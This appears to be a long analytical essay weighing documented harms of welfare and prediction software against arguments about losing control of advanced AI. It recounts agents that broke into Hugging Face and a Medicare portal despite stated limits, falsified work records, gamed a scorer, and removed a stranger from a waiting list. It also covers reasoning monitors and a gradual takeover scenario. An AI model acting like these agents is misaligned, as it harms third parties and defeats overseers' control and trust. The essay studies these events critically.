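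The trial shows that passing a bias test on old records does not guarantee fairness on new cases. The model had learned from a few thousand past investigations, a small number once divided by nationality and gender, and new applicants may have differed from old ones. A single failed pilot can't establish that fair welfare software is impossible. Amsterdam found the problem and kept the damage small because it ran a limited trial, measured the results and was willing to stop.

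Some critics had objected to the model's purpose from the start. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, told Braun, Geiger and Guo in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that he nearly fell off his chair when he heard the city planned to assess every welfare application with an algorithm. Improving the statistics can't resolve an objection to treating every applicant as a suspect. But caseworkers were already screening every application for problems, so applicants remained under suspicion after the city abandoned the model.

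### Welfare software in 2026

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, its staff will review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will make every decision, and that the department says the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21 percent of reviews turn up a payment error, so a good model could spare many people a pointless and stressful check. But the group also said the department's earlier tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and foreigners.

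Claimants can't easily find out whether the new model does the same, because the department keeps some of its criteria secret to stop people from gaming them. In October a member of parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of the suspicions proved correct, and how the results differed between protected groups. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The department could still be using AI to choose claims for review, and the answer gave no results for protected groups.

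Simpler matching also causes trouble. Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit for 23,794 parents in a crackdown on people who had supposedly left the country. Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń*, citing The Guardian, reports that 17,048 of them were entitled to the money, just over 1,100 were not, and the rest were unresolved. About 94 percent of the resolved cases were mistakes. One parent lost the benefit over a flight the family never took because their child had a seizure at check-in. Few parents who book a flight are emigrating, so most of the flags were likely to be wrong, as with the sepsis alarm. The authority could have asked the parents before stopping the payments.

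The US federal government now threatens states with financial penalties if they make too many errors in paying food stamps (SNAP). Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to catch mistakes before the money goes out. This could help families, since the official error rate includes underpayments. But the rate doesn't include people whom a state wrongly turns away, so a state can lower it by refusing doubtful applications.

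Courts can strike down a whole system, as South Africa's High Court did with the automated vetting of applicants for a relief grant introduced during the pandemic. The government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). A think tank and a campaign group brought the case and could challenge the vetting as a whole, which a person appealing a single refusal can rarely afford to do.

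## The case for putting loss of control first

Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model when the pilot went badly, and Australia ended Robodebt, though it took four years. People who put loss of control first worry about an AI system that nobody could shut down, because it would predict its makers' actions better than they could. They can accept that prediction systems cause harm and still think that people are in danger of losing the ability to correct their machines, which they still have with welfare software.

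### The argument in four premises

The main sources of the argument are Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from these and later works. In a condensed form, it has four premises:

1. It is hard to specify exactly what people want an AI system to do.
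2. Whatever its goal, a capable system will usually have reason to gain resources and to keep people from stopping it.
3. AI that speeds up AI research could improve faster than people can find and correct its faults.
4. If people lost control of a system far more capable than they are, they might never get it back.

If all four are true, developers who give such a system a slightly wrong goal may not get a second attempt.

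None of the premises requires a robot, malice or consciousness. A chess program protects its queen because losing it makes winning less likely, not out of fear or ill will. Similarly, a system might block its own shutdown simply because it can't finish a task after it has been shut down.

Staff at the AI companies made the argument more urgently in September 2026. In his resignation posts, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His former colleague Hubinger backed him up, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The Nation reports that two more researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, then announced they were leaving for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

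Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, said in a statement quoted by Ghaffary that he saw a meaningful risk that rapid progress would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. These statements show that well-informed people take the argument seriously, but whether they are right depends on whether its premises are true.

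### Getting the goal right

Russell illustrates the first premise with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. In Russell's modern version, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

Researchers have seen the same problem on a small scale. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Its reward was a proxy, like the spending figures in Obermeyer's study. Unlike the hospital software, which only ranked patients, an agent can act to raise its own score.

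A well-chosen reward doesn't guarantee the right goal either. In another case, developers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Collecting keys and opening chests went together during training, but in a new setting with plenty of keys, the agent gathered keys and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that such failures happen but doubts they will grow into catastrophes. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens no one. The tomato and chest agents were also very simple, while today's models learn from text covering nearly everything people know and care about. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours. It said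 no and gave sensible moral reasons.

That is a good answer to the usual Midas story, since a system that understands language doesn't need every exception spelled out. But a model's answer about what it would do is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task. In July, weeks after Thorstad's paper appeared, OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that an attack was outside their instructions, and then carried it out. Training a system to do what people want now seems harder than telling it what they want.

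### From useful power to total power

The second premise is known as instrumental convergence. Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain things would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual list includes staying in operation, gaining resources, becoming more intelligent and keeping one's goals unchanged.

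Thorstad objects that the argument needs a much stronger claim than instrumental convergence. For catastrophe to follow, many AI systems would have to pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument that they would. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, for example, but Thorstad still wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

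The most ambitious attempt to supply one is mathematical. Alexander Turner and four colleagues proposed a model in 2021 in which an agent moves between states, each of which carries a reward. They defined the power of a state as how well placed the agent is, on average, to collect rewards later:

Power(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the greatest total reward the agent could collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. E is the average over the sets of rewards the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

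Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on and choose among three others. If the four outcomes have different rewards, shutting down is the best choice in only a quarter of the possible ways to distribute those rewards, the ones that give it the highest reward. In their main results, Turner's team proved a general version of this. Roughly, most ways of distributing the rewards favour an option that leads to more possible futures over one that leads to fewer. Because shutdown leads to no further outcomes, most reward schemes favour avoiding it.

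Thorstad's main reply is that developers don't pick goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the street than to help her, but that doesn't make a decently brought-up passer-by likely to harm her. How likely an agent is to do harm depends on how it came to have its values, and the theorem doesn't model training.

For a second objection, suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward schemes would then favour going to Dreamland, so engineers could remove the threat by building it. A clever agent might instead treat sheep-counting as a single outcome. But then we could predict little about its behaviour from the number of outcomes, and the original argument about shutdown is no longer convincing either.

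Power in Turner's sense is also compatible with kindness, since an agent that wants to save the whales will want to be in a position to do so. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer others to interact with.

These objections largely succeed against the idea that dangerous power-seeking follows from mathematics alone, but they don't show that AI systems will be safe. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger. The worry can instead be based on how companies train their models. Other values keep Thorstad from robbing banks, but it is uncertain whether training reliably gives a model such values. Training can also work against them. In one training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack, OpenAI found that agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden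 files and grading code, and that the training then reinforced the cheating.

### How quickly AI could improve itself

Good's intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement in AI helps with the next one. Suppose AI's ability doubles in 12 months, and the better AI then helps researchers achieve the next doubling in 6 months, the one after that in 3, and so on. In theory, all the doublings would happen within two years. But if each doubling also takes twice as much work as the last, AI's help only cancels out the added difficulty, and every doubling takes 12 months.

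Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much AI speeds up research, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a survey of model use, but METR (2026) judged in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing, and partly because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. AI agents did poorly in Kapoor and colleagues' trial of open-ended research, which suggests one limit on the speed-up so far.

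Thomas Kwa of METR argues that work other than coding can also become a bottleneck, though this is his personal view and some colleagues dispute it. If researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half choosing experiments and interpreting results, AI that wrote all their code instantly could at most double their output.

Still, research can become hard to supervise before it runs without people. METR also criticised Anthropic's report for overlooking the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the rapid rise of machine intelligence, including the potential for recursive self-improvement, calls for "extreme caution", and OpenAI repeats that phrase in its policy proposals.

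People can also fall behind AI systems without an intelligence explosion. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they shouldn't. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was and let the tests resume.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July

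The tests measured how well several models could hack. Each agent received software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it had broken in. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

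OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task asked for help in a system that other agents also used, and they answered. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both safety organisations. OpenAI let them study the records on its premises for six days.

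By 12 July, agents had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers, and they obtained some private data. Hugging Face locked them out the next day and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff did not start investigating until 19 July, the day its agents also gained administrator access to part of the company's own research network.

The agents had an oddly petty purpose, which was to pass a test. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about this scorer. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they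 already had.

The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another hesitated for the same reason, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Some refused, and one called the others' actions "clearly unethical". But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board in this period joined in.

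Agents also sought access that their own tasks did not require. Wijk and colleagues had AI software classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 66 as having a broader interest in credentials or shared computing resources. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued access that might help what they called the "collective".

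This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. Agents with many different tasks pursued the same useful things, and few let their instructions stop them. It supports the modest claim that capable agents will seek power when it helps them. The agents were trying to pass a test, so their behavior is not evidence that they would seek lasting power over people. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and they couldn't run experiments on the model mainly responsible.

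Agents repeatedly risked their own tasks, and sometimes ended their own runs, to obtain information for the others, which doesn't fit the popular image of a machine guarding its off switch. One agent with plenty of its budget left reasoned that its own prospects were perhaps already close to nothing, and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This behaviour is consistent with Bostrom's logic, because staying in operation is useful to an agent only if it helps with the goal. But it suggests that developers who look only for agents protecting themselves could miss a group of agents protecting a shared project.

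### Whose failure it was

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks talk of rogue machines draws attention away from OpenAI's own failures. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Khlaaf argues that the company neglected "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. On this view, OpenAI benefits when people credit its models with autonomy they don't have.

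Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, argues that such tests call for getting round restrictions and breaking into servers. Newport cites a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI of a possible "breakaway hacking incident". Kate Klonick, a law professor, writes in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that the models escaped "because someone left the door open", and thinks this matters for legislation. The day after OpenAI admitted its role, two members of Congress proposed requiring large AI companies to build a kill switch. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to third parties. She also notes that most AI rules don't cover models used only inside a company, where this incident began.

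OpenAI's own account supports much of this. The company had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. It later measured how readily a model broke into infrastructure during these tests, and found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions reduced this tendency by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

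But Newport and Klonick were writing in July, before the detailed reports came out. Newport assumed that the attack was an attempt to get the answers and that the test called for that sort of thing. The test required the agents to break into one assigned piece of software, and in their reasoning they distinguished it from Hugging Face. Newport also calls it nonsensical to think a language model could develop malicious intent. That may be right, but the case for putting loss of control first doesn't depend on malice.

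Developers need a secure place to test agents because they can't rely on the agents to follow instructions, so the incident required a failure of training as well as containment. OpenAI was not the only company affected. The Nation reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its agents hacked other companies, and that Meta has disclosed one. Klonick, who is not sympathetic to the existential-risk camp, concedes that the camp can plausibly claim vindication.

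After the August reports, a podcaster's widely read essay described the events as the rise and fall of three "civilizations". Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes the economist Christian Catalini objecting that such language "points attention at the wrong problem". But readers can take the record of the agents' actions seriously without deciding whether the agents felt anything.

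### Losing control for good

The fourth premise, that a loss of control could be permanent, has the least evidence. The reasoning, as Swoboda and colleagues explain it, is that a superintelligent system could foresee attempts to correct it, exploit weaknesses unknown to anyone else and persuade people to help. This is plausible if such a system exists and already has the wrong goals, but it isn't evidence that either will happen. The philosopher Adam Bales also distinguishes several meanings of "disempowerment" and argues that many fall well short of existential catastrophe. A country that lets AI run its power grid, for instance, has given up some control but may still be able to take it back.

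The July agents were far from permanent control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that they never copied their models out of OpenAI's systems. The agents were still running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them by ending the tests. They also left behind messages that investigators could read.

In the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that compared with the simple cheating of six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the scenario Cotra fears, agents inside an AI company set up a hidden operation on its computers. Cotra expects them to be capable of this in about six months. The agents then draw newer and more capable models into the operation and weaken the systems that might detect it. As staff hand over more of their work, the agents gradually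 gain control of the company and of the models it builds next. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those models.

This account is useful because it replaces a sudden leap to godlike intelligence with steps that people could watch for. Many of the steps rely on access that the company grants for its own convenience. But the hidden operation would have to survive for a long time in a company that was looking for it, and the agents would need a shared aim that outlasted any single task. Nobody has found such an aim in the July agents. The 50 percent figure is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover.

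Cotra concedes that the agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky". About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsifications they found were small, fairly obvious attempts to fool the automated scorer, not people. Cotra worries that later agents could use the same methods against human investigators, who might then get no clear warning.

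OpenAI cited the incident as one of two reasons for greater caution in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. The other was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. For the latest models it planned to release, OpenAI had paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

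The pause shows that a leading company can still stop when something goes wrong, even when stopping sets it back considerably. But OpenAI decided alone when to stop and for how long, and its rivals had no duty to do the same.

OpenAI also extended the automated monitoring that reads a model's written reasoning as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff must stop the run if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This monitoring would probably have worked in July, because the agents wrote down what they were doing. But researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match its motives. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI knew of this risk and had designed its training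 to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

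## The case for treating both as one problem

In June 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that the Australian government uses to publish health statistics. People worried about data-processing harm could blame the agency for leaving its files exposed, while those worried about loss of control could blame the agent for breaking in. Some researchers think cases like this belong to a single problem. They give different reasons: the usual labels for the two camps are confused, harm done now can make a later catastrophe more likely, and the same fault lies behind both kinds of failure. A reader could accept any one of these reasons and reject the others.

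### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

Researchers often say that one camp works on "near-term" issues and the other on "long-term" ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that people use these words to answer four different questions: whether the problem comes from today's systems or much more capable ones, how soon society will feel the effects, how certain those effects are, and how large they might be. Each answer is a matter of degree, and a problem can be near-term on one question and long-term on another.

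Writers often use different criteria to define near-term and long-term issues. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. That scheme has no clear place for existing software whose effects last for decades. If Illinois is right that the US government keeps its street face scans for 15 years, a scan from 2026 could still cause trouble in 2041. OpenAI's July incident, by contrast, involved a model too new for release but did its damage within days.

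The labels have also led people to misunderstand each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether working on the risk now is important and likely to achieve anything, which the survey couldn't settle.

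Clearer words would prevent that sort of confusion, but they wouldn't make the camps agree. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that some of the disagreement is about values. A person who thinks we should help the worst off first may choose to work on welfare software even if superintelligence is five years away. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the divide comes mainly from the choice between problems that are well understood and ones that might be enormous.

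Some of what seemed speculative when they wrote has since been documented. They quote Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, who said in 2015 that he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. His reasoning was that nobody had been there, so nobody could do useful work on the problem. Investigators can now read thousands of messages from agents that broke out of a test. The step from there to extinction is still speculative.

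### Small harms that add up

The causal argument uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which is something that may not threaten humanity's future by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers, because it could push governments to build and use more destructive weapons. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI systems already in use could also be risk factors, even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

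People who argue for treating both as one problem give the example of the software that chooses which posts people see on social media. Companies tune it to keep users on the site, and posts that make people angry keep them there. Voters become more polarised, the politicians they elect become less willing to compromise, and parliaments find it harder to pass laws against any large danger. In a pandemic, the same software can spread rumours about vaccines and weaken the public trust that quarantine and vaccination depend on. Rivalry between states is another example. A government that fears falling behind in AI may skip safety precautions, and may still be skipping them when it builds a system it can't control.

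Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew these connections as a diagram. In it, tension between states leads to five of the six sources of existential risk they considered, while state surveillance of citizens leads to only one, a lasting repressive regime. They rightly call any conclusion about relative size "speculative at best", because an arrow shows only that a connection is conceivable. The result is also awkward for anyone who hopes this argument will strengthen the case for worrying about data-processing harms, because surveillance, one of the most serious of them, looks less important than tension between states.

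In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) goes further. Ord and others describe an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh proposes a second route, in which many smaller disruptions, each survivable on its own, gradually weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

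The paper illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated videos have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is routine in democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't restore order, partly because citizens no longer believe them after years of fake news, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

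Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as Covid showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But Covid also showed that a connected world can recover from a very large shock. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and that governments should monitor for critical thresholds, but leaves open where those thresholds are. Until someone can say what would count as getting close to one, it is hard to distinguish a society that is slowly weakening from one with temporary problems.

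Harm can also lead to repair. Robodebt damaged trust in the Australian government but also led to a royal commission, and the childcare scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet. Whether harms accumulate depends on whether institutions learn from them faster than new harms occur, and the accumulation argument includes no way to estimate this.

A more modest version of the causal argument, which doesn't depend on the blackouts of 2040, seems stronger. Overseeing any AI system requires officials who understand it and a legal right to see how it works. Patients suing UnitedHealth still can't get the source code of nH Predict, and British claimants can't find out all the criteria that select them for review. A government that had learned to inspect this kind of software would be better prepared to inspect an AI company's agents. This gives people who fear loss of control a practical reason to care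 about welfare software.

### The wrong target

A more technical argument is that the two problems share a mechanism, in which a system does well on a proxy and badly on the thing that mattered. A hospital's software ranked patients by their likely cost when the hospital wanted to find the sickest, and OpenAI's agents pursued a test score when the company wanted to measure their skill. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, told Scientific American that the Hugging Face attack "shows the problem of misspecified goals", a phrase that would also fit the hospital's software.

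The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an electronic intelligence agency, warns of "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user intended. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a small example. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a fitness class that had sold out. The assistant found a security flaw and booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. This harm has already happened to an ordinary person, and it came from the kind of behaviour that worries people concerned about superintelligence.

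But the hospital's software is like an agent only in some ways. Suppose a benefits office with 10,000 open claims trains a prediction system to find the ones staff can close quickly. The simple claims then go first, and people with complicated illnesses wait. That is unfair, but the system only orders a list, and the office can correct it by training it on a different target, as Obermeyer's team did.

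Now suppose the office tells an agent to reduce the number of open claims. The agent could mark claims as duplicates. If the office forbids that, the agent could ask every claimant for a document, set a one-day deadline and close the claims of everyone who misses it. Each new rule blocks one method, and a more capable agent will find more methods. The problem can therefore get worse as the agent becomes more capable, rather than staying about the same as it does when the prediction system becomes more accurate.

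The agents at OpenAI also wrote that the attack was outside their instructions, then continued it. The hospital software can't do this because it contains no description of the programme's purpose. Giving the software a better target would have fixed most of the hospital's problem, but it isn't clear that a better target would be enough for an agent that can state the rule it is breaking.

Some data-processing harms don't involve a wrong target. A government that uses accurate face recognition to list the people at a protest gets what it wanted, and Robodebt's averaging didn't optimise anything. The shared mechanism is real, but it connects only some data-processing harms to some of the worries about robots and superintelligence.

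### The break-in at Medicare

The Australian case began when OpenAI, in an internal test, gave an agent the ordinary task of researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

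The portal refused some of the agent's requests. The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the data it saw included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

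OpenAI's security staff had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company told Services Australia on 10 September, by emailing an address for public reports of security flaws. Nobody there noticed the email until the following afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

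Someone worried about data-processing harm would start with Services Australia, which holds information on about 27.5 million people, according to the Australian National Audit Office. The agency left an old, poorly protected system open to the internet, and it has been slow to report its own failures. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency had reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 cases, it waited 50 days or more after learning of the breach to report it. OpenAI took about four weeks to report this incident, counting from the date by which it had recorded it. Human hackers have also done far more damage. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several earlier cases, including a 2022 attack on the health insurer Medibank that compromised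 the personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million customers.

Someone worried about loss of control would focus on the agent's behavior. Newport had dismissed the Hugging Face attack partly because the test called for hacking, but this agent had only been asked to look up some figures. Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Its makers took weeks to discover what it had done, and the Australian government didn't notice until OpenAI wrote to it. The next agent to behave this way might be working on a system that does hold patient records.

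Both accounts fit the facts, and both the portal's security and the agent's training need fixing. A properly secured portal would have stopped this agent but wouldn't have made the next one respect a refusal. Better training might have made this agent give up, but the portal would still have been open to anyone else who found the flaw.

The government's response addresses part of both concerns. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in November the government accepted every recommendation of a review into the incident. It plans to make AI companies report breaches and to create a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, with legislation due in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that for now they decide for themselves whether to tell anyone. Such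 a duty would help citizens whose records an agent had opened, and give safety researchers evidence they now get only when a company chooses to publish it.

### Who writes with whom

The two camps rarely work together, which is odd if they have this much in common. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure the separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms typical of AI safety, the field that studies loss of control, and 102 typical of AI ethics, which studies bias and other present harms. They then used a language model to remove off-topic papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

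Of the papers, 44.6 percent matched only safety terms, 45.9 percent matched only ethics terms, and 9.5 percent matched both. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one camp. If authors had chosen partners without regard to camp, only about half would have been. For every 100 collaborations between the camps, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics.

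But 51 percent of those 4,564 authors had some work matching each set of terms. The published percentages fit together only if the count has two groups, so it must either leave out the authors with both kinds of work or assign each of them to one side. An account that began with these authors would make the field seem much less divided.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the camps. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and 88.1 percent of these ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. This is weak evidence of separation, because the figure was still 86.4 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. A few prolific people connect most research networks, whatever the subject. The share of safety and ethics researchers who can reach each other through five or fewer links is better evidence. It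 was 16.9 percent, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random.

The study counts only joint papers, so it can't show whether the camps read each other's work, and it leaves out journals and company reports. Still, the separation in who works with whom seems real, though milder than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" suggests.

They trace the divide partly to different training. Safety research grew out of philosophical work on superintelligence, and safety researchers tend to treat a failure as the result of a badly specified objective. Ethics researchers draw on law and the social study of technology, and ask who chose the objective and whom it serves. They also say that talk of extinction diverts attention and money, while engineers say that calls for "justice" are hard to turn into changes to a model. Kasirzadeh adds that many prominent writers on existential risk hold views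 such as longtermism, which people working on present harms often find objectionable or irrelevant. Personal slights have probably added to the tension. In 2023 Hinton told CNN that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

Roytburg and Miller complain that the division has spread to policy, and that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, a survey of the evidence by experts from many countries, largely neglected bias and fairness. This criticism is somewhat harsh, because the report had sections on both bias and loss of control. They want the two fields to share tests, such as one that a model passes only if it resists attempts to get around its safeguards and also treats different groups fairly. They also suggest that the tools safety researchers developed for examining the inside of a model could help ethics researchers audit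 it.

### What a joint agenda might drop

People who work on present harms have reason to be wary of offers of a joint programme. AI companies employ many of the leading researchers on loss of control, but no comparable industry pays people to find faults in welfare software. In a joint programme, whoever provides the money and computers could decide which half of a shared test matters more. This is a prediction, and independent funding might prevent the problem.

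Australia's plans show how an AI law could unintentionally leave out data-processing harms. Albanese said that companies would have to report "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents". A score that wrongly flags disabled claimants isn't a cyber incident, and few people would call it misaligned behaviour if the software worked as its designers planned. Unless the legislation defines these terms broadly, a law prompted by a breach at a welfare agency might not help people wrongly flagged by the agency's own software.

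Some remedies also differ in kind. Kasirzadeh thinks the risk of a sudden takeover calls for central control, with international monitoring of advanced AI like that for nuclear weapons. Harms that build up slowly call for many regulators, each watching its own sector and sharing what it finds. Kasirzadeh would combine the two approaches in a single framework. This is possible in principle, but a government would still have to divide its money and experts between them.

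The rules that help most in one case may be useless in the other. A parent whose child benefit has stopped needs a letter explaining why, a person to talk to and payments that continue until someone has checked the case. These measures would not stop an AI agent that had taken over part of a company's network. Halting the largest training runs might prevent such an agent from existing, but it would not have stopped the Robodebt letters.

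## How to weigh documented harm against uncertain catastrophe

A government that hires an expert to correct its welfare software can't spend the same salary on someone to examine the most advanced AI models. The harm from welfare software is certain but limited, because most people never suffer it. Losing control of advanced AI may never happen, but it could kill everyone. Officials who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whom to hire.

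### The expected-value argument

The usual argument for starting with the catastrophe rests on expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone means 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. None of the studies of medical software, face recognition or risk scores found close to 8,000 deaths, though most of them didn't count deaths. The calculation includes only people alive today, so someone who rejects longtermism can still accept it.

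But the size of a risk doesn't settle where money should go. That depends on how far a given effort lowers the probability:

expected deaths prevented = people at risk × reduction in probability

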